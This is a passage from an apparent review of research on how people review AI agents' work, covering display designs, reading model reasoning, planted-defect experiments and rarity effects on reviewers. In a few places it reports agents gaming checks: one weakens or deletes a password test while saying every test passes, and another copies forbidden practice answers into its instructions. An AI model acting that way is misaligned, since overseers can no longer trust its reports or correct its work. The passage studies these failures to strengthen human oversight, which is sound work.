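Participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Even with a person involved, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task, and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

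The mistakes were small but changed the result. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the agent had added only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, but only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

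Participants found the display wordy and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer, and some went back to the steps only if something in the answer looked unlikely. Reviewers who do this will catch an absurd total but may miss a believable one based on an estimated ticket price. Clearer warnings would not have helped everyone, since one participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website but trusted it anyway.

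These counts include both people who missed a problem and people who noticed one that they and the agent could not fix. The study is therefore better evidence of what kinds of errors people miss than of how often they miss them.

### Process or outcome

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main actions in boxes, with arrows for their order. A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A checklist showed the task's requirements, with ticks beside those the agent had met. Below these, it showed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum memberships would not bring guests.

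Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged nine finished tasks. Each display covered three tasks, two of which the agent had answered incorrectly. The original list of steps was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
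| Checklist with assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

(On some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response.)

The checklist did best and the flowchart worst at exposing wrong answers, but the comparison is weak. Each display had its own tasks, so the errors in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to find. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, a difference of six answers out of 23 could be due to chance. People also spent about two minutes longer on each task with the checklist, and that extra time may have helped as much as the layout.

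Several people who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one said they could have followed a similar process themselves. An agent can botch a step in a sensible plan, and a flowchart leaves out the details that would reveal the mistake. In the flagged coding run, the flowchart might read "change the settings, update the tests, run the tests, report" whether the agent had repaired the password test or weakened it.

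Other people were reassured because the display showed some evidence for each criterion. One accepted a wrong answer after noting that the display had all the information they would have relied on. When one point had several screenshots, people often skipped some of them.

Yet people also used the process to find errors. One participant worked out that the agent had never read the individual reviews to see whether each reviewer had a child, although the task required it. Without the process, people struggled to make sense of the result. They went back to the original list eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. One complained that the checklist left the context "very torn apart". Another pointed out that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see if a summary changes the order of the steps.

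Regardless of the scores, the checklist had the advantage that it could show when the agent had looked for something and failed to find it. One participant said that in such cases the other two displays gave an impression of confidence with hardly any reason for it.

### As many misses, with more confidence

The display in the final study combined the designs. It kept the full list of steps and added a short summary, requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the reviewer to the steps and screenshots behind it.

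Twelve new participants judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the standard list. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely. The researchers wrote the requirements and annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. This makes the test more realistic, because software that relied on the agent's account would make the same mistake.

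The effects in the table are differences in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Standard list | New display | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds per answer | 233 | 221 | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Seconds when people found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
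| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the standard list and none with the new one. The interval for accuracy is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

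The 41-second saving on the errors people found is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero. Only the rise in confidence on missed errors has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. That result is based on 11 judgments per display, and the calculation treats these as independent although one person could contribute two.

If the rise is real, it is more harmful than a general increase in confidence would be. With the standard list, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. Sending the least confident approvals to a second reviewer would therefore have helped a team find wrong answers with the standard list, but hardly at all with the new display.

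Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks, which were easy to see and sometimes wrong, misled participants. One participant said a check mark makes the system look completely certain. Another said that with so many requirements they would check only some, but would still be glad to have them all. Participants tended to check the parts where correctness was obvious, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and then missed an error elsewhere. Confirming several easy items may make reviewers feel thorough even if they haven't checked the one that matters.

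Accuracy may also have been similar because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so accuracy might differ more between the two displays when people rely on them entirely.

Every participant also felt, on at least one task, that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough. Links from each claim to its source don't show a reviewer what the agent never looked at. In the coding run, a green check mark beside "every test passes" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the missing password check. The checklist would need a separate requirement that the tests still check what they checked before.

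### Atlas and the paths an agent rejected

An agent's assumptions and abandoned ideas are especially hard to recover from a list of steps. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, some of whom left agents working for more than 19 hours. All twelve had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to distrust the result.

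Suh and colleagues divide an agent's run into three levels, building on Russell and colleagues' idea that people search for a representation that suits their question. The goal is what the researcher wanted to find out. The decisions are what the agent chose, considered and set aside. The artifacts are what it produced, such as lists of papers, hypotheses and experiments. Their tool, Atlas, links the levels, so a reviewer can start from a finding, open the decision that led to it and compare that decision with the goal.

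Artifacts can appear in six arrangements, including a table, a timeline and a graph of which finding supports which hypothesis. Decisions appear as a tree with the goal at its root. Each turn the agent took is a node, and the branches show the directions it pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its reasons. If a reviewer sees in one arrangement that the agent collected very few papers on a topic, they might find in the tree that it ruled the topic out because the question was too vague, and can then decide whether they agree.

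To test Atlas, 14 researchers each supplied two questions from their own work. An agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each question and produced about 170 artifacts. Each researcher then reviewed the agent's work on one question in Atlas and on the other in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. Both interfaces included the rejected and deferred paths but presented them differently.

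Participants rated Atlas higher than the chat window, with medians of 6.0 and 3.8 out of 7 for understanding the agent's decisions and 6.0 and 4.0 for making sense of what the agent had produced. Median workload was 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat window. Every participant felt more confident about what to do next with Atlas, and eight treated the rejected and deferred paths as a list of ideas to return to.

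All of these results are self-reports. The study did not measure whether people understood the decisions correctly or found more mistakes, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish better verification. The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why greater confidence can't substitute for measuring these outcomes. The best evidence of a practical benefit is a single case from a week in which six participants used Atlas in their own work. One of them had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

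The tree also depends on the agent's honesty and diligence, because its branches come from the agent's notes about its own decisions. In one of the five phases of each research cycle, the agent is told to list two or three deferred options unless only one path is plausible. Runs had 22 deferred options on average, and the agent may have listed some only to follow this instruction. A choice that the agent doesn't write down, such as using a sample of 20, has no branch. A tree full of carefully rejected alternatives could therefore reassure a reviewer just as a reasonable-looking flowchart could.

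### AgentGUI and faster lookup

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured whether people correctly answered questions about an agent's work. Their display visually separates the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, charts how long each activity took, and puts files and commands in their own tabs. Eight participants each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and a similar number about another run in the Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer for the same agent. The questions covered what the agent did overall, how it spent its time, which files it produced, what commands it ran and what went wrong.

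People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), though a low score of 50% with the dashboard contributed to that gap. The time savings were clearest for questions about files and about how the agent spent its time. AgentGUI has a chart of the agent's time, while dashboard users had to work from message timestamps.

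The study had only eight participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but it is decent evidence that a better layout makes facts quicker to look up. That is useful to a reviewer who already knows what to ask. However, the quiz gave participants the questions and indicated where to find the relevant information, while a reviewer has to think of the question first.

The study could also have used these runs to test people's judgment. In two of them, an agent attempted the same task, which was to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions. In one run, the agent copied the answers to the practice questions into its instructions, which the task forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. In the other, the agent noticed it was doing the same thing, rewrote the instructions and scored 45% on the test. The study used five kinds of question,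 but none was about whether a run was acceptable. Showing people both runs and asking which one broke the rules would have been much closer to oversight.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many displays include the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. This text reads like an account of how the model reached its conclusion, so reviewers may use it to work out what caused a decision. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They deleted one sentence at a time from two models' reasoning about simple maths problems and checked whether a particular later sentence changed. Eighty people then saw the reasoning with four earlier sentences marked, and had to choose which one's removal had changed the later sentence.

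Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised this only to 40%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. They scored 38% on text from DeepSeek-R1 but 21% on text from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. Their intuitions about Qwen-3 may therefore have been systematically wrong, although there were only about 25 questions per model.

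An example shows why the task is hard and why the result is narrower than it sounds. The problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gives the distance, which is the obvious choice, changed nothing, presumably because the distance was also in the problem. But when a remark about breaking the problem down step by step was removed, the model began its next sentence differently. The test concerns the wording of one later sentence, not the final answer, so a reader could follow the logic of a solution perfectly and still fail it.

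Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how each step of a model's solution affected its final answer, but tested AI judges instead of people. After each step, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They considered a step consequential if it changed that probability by more than ten percentage points, and only about 2% of steps in the main test did. In one geometry problem, a remark about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the probability from 52% to 94%, whereas a similar remark about the problem's setup had no effect.

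AI judges that read only the text were poor at identifying the consequential steps, and training helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When the better trained judges chose the top 0.5% of steps, more than half of their choices in wrong solutions were consequential, compared with at most 29% in right ones. The judges may have succeeded on wrong solutions partly by choosing the step that stated the answer, which was often the consequential one. The test used small models' reasoning on maths problems, so the results may not apply to agents, but they suggest that a tool that highlights "key steps" by reading the text could direct reviewers to the wrong places.

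*GPO* (2025) reports a more positive result. Fifty students read a model's reasoning on five problems and, for each, chose the most critical of four steps. Depending on the problem, between 44% and 88% picked the step that an algorithm had identified as critical. However, the other three steps were chosen at random, so many may have been obviously minor, and agreeing with an algorithm is a weaker test than predicting a measured effect. People can probably recognise an important-looking step among unimportant ones, but there is little evidence that they can tell what drove a model's answer.

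A reviewer can still learn a lot from an agent's reasoning without reconstructing its causes. In Zhang's example, the agent mentioned the deleted test in its reasoning but not in its summary. Visible reasoning may be becoming less useful to reviewers, though. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it now shows less of how models solve hard problems. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve ones that take about 6 minutes.

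Like other explanations, displayed reasoning can make people more willing to accept a conclusion. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning and about 81% to 82% of the time with it, whether the reasoning was brief or long. A reviewer who knows that the agent had no permission to touch a file is in a similar position. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and that missing steps were the hardest flaw to detect.

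### What ratings can stand for

Ratings of effort can be a fair guide to how much work a display takes to use. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people reported less effort with the display that also let them answer faster. The amount of work matters because people skip burdensome checks, as the Ariane analysts did. Complaints are also useful for identifying which parts of a display confuse people, and people may not use a tool they dislike.

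Ratings of clarity or understanding are much less informative about errors. A reviewer who overlooks a mistake is unaware of it, so the run may seem perfectly clear. Someone who rates their understanding of an agent's decisions at 6 out of 7 can't know about a decision the display omitted.

Two studies that collected both ratings and behaviour found that a display could change users' ratings without a matching change in their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that lists the claims in an AI's answers about scientific papers and the evidence for each. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less, and their confidence hardly changed. In *ReTrace* (2025), people found two visual displays of a model's reasoning easier to understand than the raw text. They judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text,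 16 with one display and 17 with the other. The questions were too easy for these scores to reveal a moderate benefit, but a researcher who had collected only the ratings might have inferred one.

Ratings also depend on the question asked. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people ranked the original list of steps last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first. In the Atlas study, three people said they preferred the chat window for keeping their place, although they had earlier rated Atlas at least as high as the chat window for this.

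Even a reliable drop in reported workload may mean either that checking became easier or that people checked less because the display looked complete. To tell which, a researcher has to know where the errors are and count how many of them people find.

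## Experiments with planted defects

In an experiment with planted defects, researchers mix items that contain a known fault with items that don't, and give them to people who don't know which are which. The researchers control how common the faults are and whether anything on the screen reveals them.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used this design to study people overseeing a coding agent. They first interviewed twelve regular users of AI. It took a visible error for several of them to notice that they weren't checking the AI's work. One started paying attention again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

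In the main study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass some automatic checks before participants could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The order of the tasks varied between participants. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks.

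Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. If a team had sent every solution rated 3 or lower to a second reviewer, that reviewer would have seen only 9 of the 43.

Self-rated thoroughness was a better indicator than confidence of whether people had fixed a defect. It averaged 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. However, people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so a rating is informative only when compared with that person's usual rating. Finding a defect may also make people feel they were thorough.

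People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference in checking time was smaller. On tasks where they fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could therefore mistake careful review for inattention.

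Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart measures and breathing, but none proved useful. Some differences in eye movements disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures, and heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the two. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

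### Where the checking broke down

One task was to add up what each member of a gym owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. But if someone entered a charge and an equal refund, the total would be the amount of the charge instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs and messages to work out how far people got with each silent defect. The table covers the 43 defects that people didn't fix.

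| Where the checking stopped | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

People did some extra checking on 65 of the 71 tasks, so doing nothing explains few of the failures. But in 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested anything specific to the task's requirements. Some just told the agent to handle edge cases or to write the tests. When people had evidence that could reveal the defect, they usually fixed it, in 26 of 35 cases.

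Reviewers may therefore need help deciding what to test more than they need encouragement to check. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could show which requirements the existing checks don't cover. In the flagged coding run, such a tool might show that no remaining test tries to start the software without a password. Nobody has yet tested whether this would help.

Participants did extra checking about as often in the second round as in the first, but they recognised 54% of the silent defects, up from 31%, and fixed 51%, up from 28%. They had just seen their first-round results, and one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. The second-round results may therefore apply more to people who know they are being tested than to everyday reviewers.

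### One correct task later

Several interviewees said that a visible failure made them careful again, and the study tested how long this lasts. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between (exact test, p = 0.046).

The study gives some reason to suspect that alertness fades quickly after a visible failure, but it doesn't show how quickly. People caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so if one success had simply made the warning wear off, the catch rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The 9% comes from 11 tasks done by only six people, who may have been weaker programmers or just unlucky.

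### Doctors and AI reviewers

Professionals also miss planted errors in AI output. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct it adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

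Other researchers have planted the errors in an AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Part of each gap comes from the loss of good advice, but experience didn't fully protect radiologists from bad advice.

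AI reviewers seem to have a different weakness, which is noticing omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that the physicians, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but people may help catch what an agent left out, such as a deleted test that it never mentioned.

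### Why people miss rare problems

Two-thirds of the programming tasks began with faulty code, 4 of the 18 drafts contained errors, and 12 of the 40 later suggestions to radiologists were wrong. Bad runs are often much rarer than this, and rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of them.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people looking for a target among other objects miss it more often when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulated baggage check, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets in the laboratory when at most one display in ten contains one. It also gives miss rates of up to 30% for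 radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners, but rarity may not account for all of those misses.

A fairer test compares how reviewers do on the same cases when defects are rare and when they are common. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine screening than in that session.

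The main cause seems to be a shift in the criterion, which is how suspicious people must be before they object. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects, did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

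Suppose a reviewer has the d′ of 1.8 from the earlier example. In a study where half the runs are bad, a neutral criterion (c = 0) would give a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. At work, where 1% of runs are bad, c might rise to 0.9. The reviewer would catch only 50% of bad runs, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. A team that relied on the study would expect the reviewer to miss 18 of every 100 bad runs, but the reviewer would miss 50.

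Some of this shift is sensible, but if a miss were 40 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the best c would be only 0.5.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because rarity pushes them all in the same direction. If three reviewers each catch a bad run with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that a majority catches it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers each have an independent 80% chance of catching a bad run, their majority vote catches 90% of bad runs, but if each has a 40% chance, it catches only 35%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop among students who looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed such cells, individual students missed 51% of those images, and majority votes missed more.

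### When attention drifts

Reviewers may also become less attentive during long stretches of acceptable runs. In vigilance decline, detection falls the longer someone keeps watch. This is separate from the prevalence effect, which depends on how rare defects are, but reviewers are likely to face both.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, prevalence explained little about the misses beyond what mind wandering explained.

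Dewis and colleagues still think rarity also has some direct effect. In their study, mind wandering was associated with more false alarms as well as more misses, whereas a more cautious criterion should reduce false alarms. If people miss bad runs because they have stopped concentrating, telling them to be more suspicious won't solve the problem. But the researchers could only observe mind wandering, not assign people to it, so something else, such as fatigue, could have caused both the wandering and the errors.

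People in the programming study showed no sign of declining vigilance. They caught more defects in the second half, even though their physical arousal fell. But six varied tasks are a poor test of how well someone reviews their two-hundredth transcript of the week.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that several obvious remedies have failed in visual search. Making people wait before they answered did not remove the prevalence effect. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. That last result is a reason to doubt that marking unread steps in a transcript would be enough by itself, although a transcript takes far longer to search than a screen of letters. Studies disagree about whether having two people search helps.

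The prevalence effect did vanish when researchers asked people which object most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. But people then pick something in every display, and the effect returned when a second question asked whether the chosen object was really a target. Similarly, a reviewer who is asked to pick the most suspicious step in each run might pick the right one and then dismiss it.

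### Planting faults in live work

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in one study, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms. Many airports plant targets continuously. Their X-ray machines project a stored image of a gun, bomb or other threat onto the images of some passengers' bags, and the screener then learns that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three purposes of this system: making threats seem less rare, giving screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, and measuring screeners' performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their hit rate is too low.

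There is some evidence that this helps. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the system's performance data is classified, at least in the United States, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

Becker and colleagues' own experiments show the effects of planting more clearly. Students searched 250 displays for a T that appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the other Ts without increasing false alarms. But false alarms were so rare in this easy task that the experiment could hardly have detected a change in students' criterion for reporting a T.

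The benefit did not spread to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and when the researchers planted only one of the letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter planted most often, which may explain the result. If a team planted only runs with deleted tests, its reviewers might get better at spotting deleted tests but not leaked customer data. Zhong and colleagues saw something similar in a strong AI judge, which caught less cheating after they gave it examples.

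Feedback can also make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people received feedback after every item, probably because almost all of it confirmed that nothing was there. The effect of feedback may depend on how common it makes problems seem. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a working platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. The rest came without feedback, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When 50% of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, rather than 20%, people missed fewer such cells in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms.

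The known answers were also useful for correcting people's judgments afterwards. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers adjusted it with the formula

log-odds of corrected probability = α × log-odds of stated probability + β

The images with known answers determine α and β. If both are 1, for example, a stated probability of 30% is adjusted to 54%. When only a fifth of the known images showed cancerous cells, majority votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. Averaging nine people's probabilities, with an adjustment both before and after averaging, reduced the misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Adjusting only the individual answers increased the misses. Few teams could assign nine reviewers to each transcript, so this method suits short items better than whole runs.

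Planting also takes reviewers' time. To raise prevalence from 1% to 10%, a team must add one planted bad run for every ten real ones. If each run takes five minutes to review, this adds 50 minutes per 100 real runs, plus the time spent on any additional false alarms. A second reviewer may be a better use of that time, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

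### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 bags with planted threats. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun passed through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not leave it. They considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

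Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted threats, which probably overstates the share of real ones they would catch. Hit rates are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more planted threats also do better on certification tests. But screeners may learn to look for signs of a planted image instead of signs of a weapon. A reviewer could similarly learn to recognize planted edits by their style if it differed from the rest of an agent's code.

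Even realistic faults vary greatly in difficulty. In the programming study, participants fixed 9 of 12 defects in the refund task but only 1 of 12 in a task where the code merged classes that ran back to back. The overall rate of 39% would have been 22% with only the three hardest tasks and 57% with only the three easiest, so it reflects the researchers' choice of defects as much as the participants' ability.

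A better approach is to base planted faults on mistakes that AI systems plausibly make. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests an AI reviewer on financial reports with planted errors, including figures from the wrong period or another company. It also counts how many source figures the reviewer looks up, so researchers can distinguish a failure to check from a failure to understand. But researchers can't match the mix of real errors without knowing what it is, and Litvak says it is unknown even for published papers.

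Comparing two displays is easier than estimating how many real faults people miss, because both groups can review the same planted faults. But the choice of faults can favour one display. A tool that highlights changed tests, for example, would score well if every planted fault were a changed test. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest preparing complete images in advance and checking their quality, which avoids badly placed threats. The equivalent for agent review would be a library of recorded runs in which an agent actually misbehaved, though it would contain only misconduct that someone had already noticed.

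## Records of review in everyday work

Records of everyday review seldom include known answers, as tests with planted faults do, but they show how people review under real deadlines, when their mistakes have consequences.

### The same advertisements with and without flags

One of the most informative records comes from a company that uses AI to turn online product listings into 15-second video ads. Each ad has four or five generated scenes, and the AI sometimes invents details, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how five of the company's reviewers checked 120 ads containing 562 scenes. An AI judge compared each scene with photographs of the product and listed what looked wrong. Reviewers had to accept or reject every finding, and accepting one copied it into their own answer.

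Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products. On a separate set of 120 scenes that people had labelled before the judge existed, 26 of its 56 flags were right, a precision of 0.46. Reviewers seem to have accepted many false findings, but the two figures come from different scenes. The judge flagged 47% of the labelled scenes and 70% of the scenes under review, so the reviewed ads may have had more defects.

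In the labelled set, the judge caught 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 good ones. If those rates also held in the review, a rough calculation suggests that about 65% of the reviewed scenes were defective and 84% of the flags were right, so reviewers may have rejected some correct findings. If instead defects were only as common as in the labelled set (24%) and the judge raised more false alarms than it had there, about 31% of its flags were right, and reviewers accepted far too many.

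Two people later reviewed 60 of the ads with the judge's findings hidden. One was new to the ads, and the other had reviewed them two weeks earlier with the findings visible.

| Who reviewed the 60 ads | Judge's findings | Scenes where they marked the product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in the original review | Shown | 58% |
| Returning reviewer, first time | Shown | 57% |
| Returning reviewer, two weeks later | Hidden | 19% |
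| New reviewer | Hidden | 33% |

The findings may have helped people keep looking. Without them, the returning reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same person's marks showed no steady decline with the findings, but the new reviewer's marks did not decline even without them. Even when people spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad without the findings, they marked 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the original majority on the same ads.

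Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags from a second judge, which checked for mispronounced words. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on products but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings.

The findings also seem to have swayed people, as early verdicts do in laboratory experiments. When a third judge flagged seven lines of script, the returning reviewer marked all seven with the findings on screen and only one without them. The new reviewer's product marks matched the product judge's flags only slightly more often than random marks would have. The judge had flagged 74% of the scenes this reviewer marked and 68% of all the scenes. The judge, the reviewer or both must often have been wrong.

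Whether the findings did more good than harm depends on what share of the scenes were really defective. If around 60% were, people without the findings missed most of the defects. If a quarter were, those people marked about the right number, and the findings led others to mark more than twice as many as they should have. Blind labels for a sample of the reviewed scenes would show which figure is closer. The difference matters commercially because the company's rules require it to reject a whole ad if one scene has a wrong product. Based on the majority's marks, it would have rejected 117 of the 120 ads unless someone overruled those marks.

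The judges also missed problems that people found. In 60 of the 88 reviews where someone marked a problem with the script, the script judge had found none. If the software had skipped the script question whenever the judge found no problem, it would not have asked the reviewers about the script in those 60 cases.

### Agreeing with a label on the screen

Teams often evaluate an automatic label by how frequently reviewers agree with it. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) did this in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* with software that labels the behaviour of AI agents. The agents solved arithmetic problems using a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. Some of the labels recorded whether the final answer was correct and whether the agent had re-checked a calculation.

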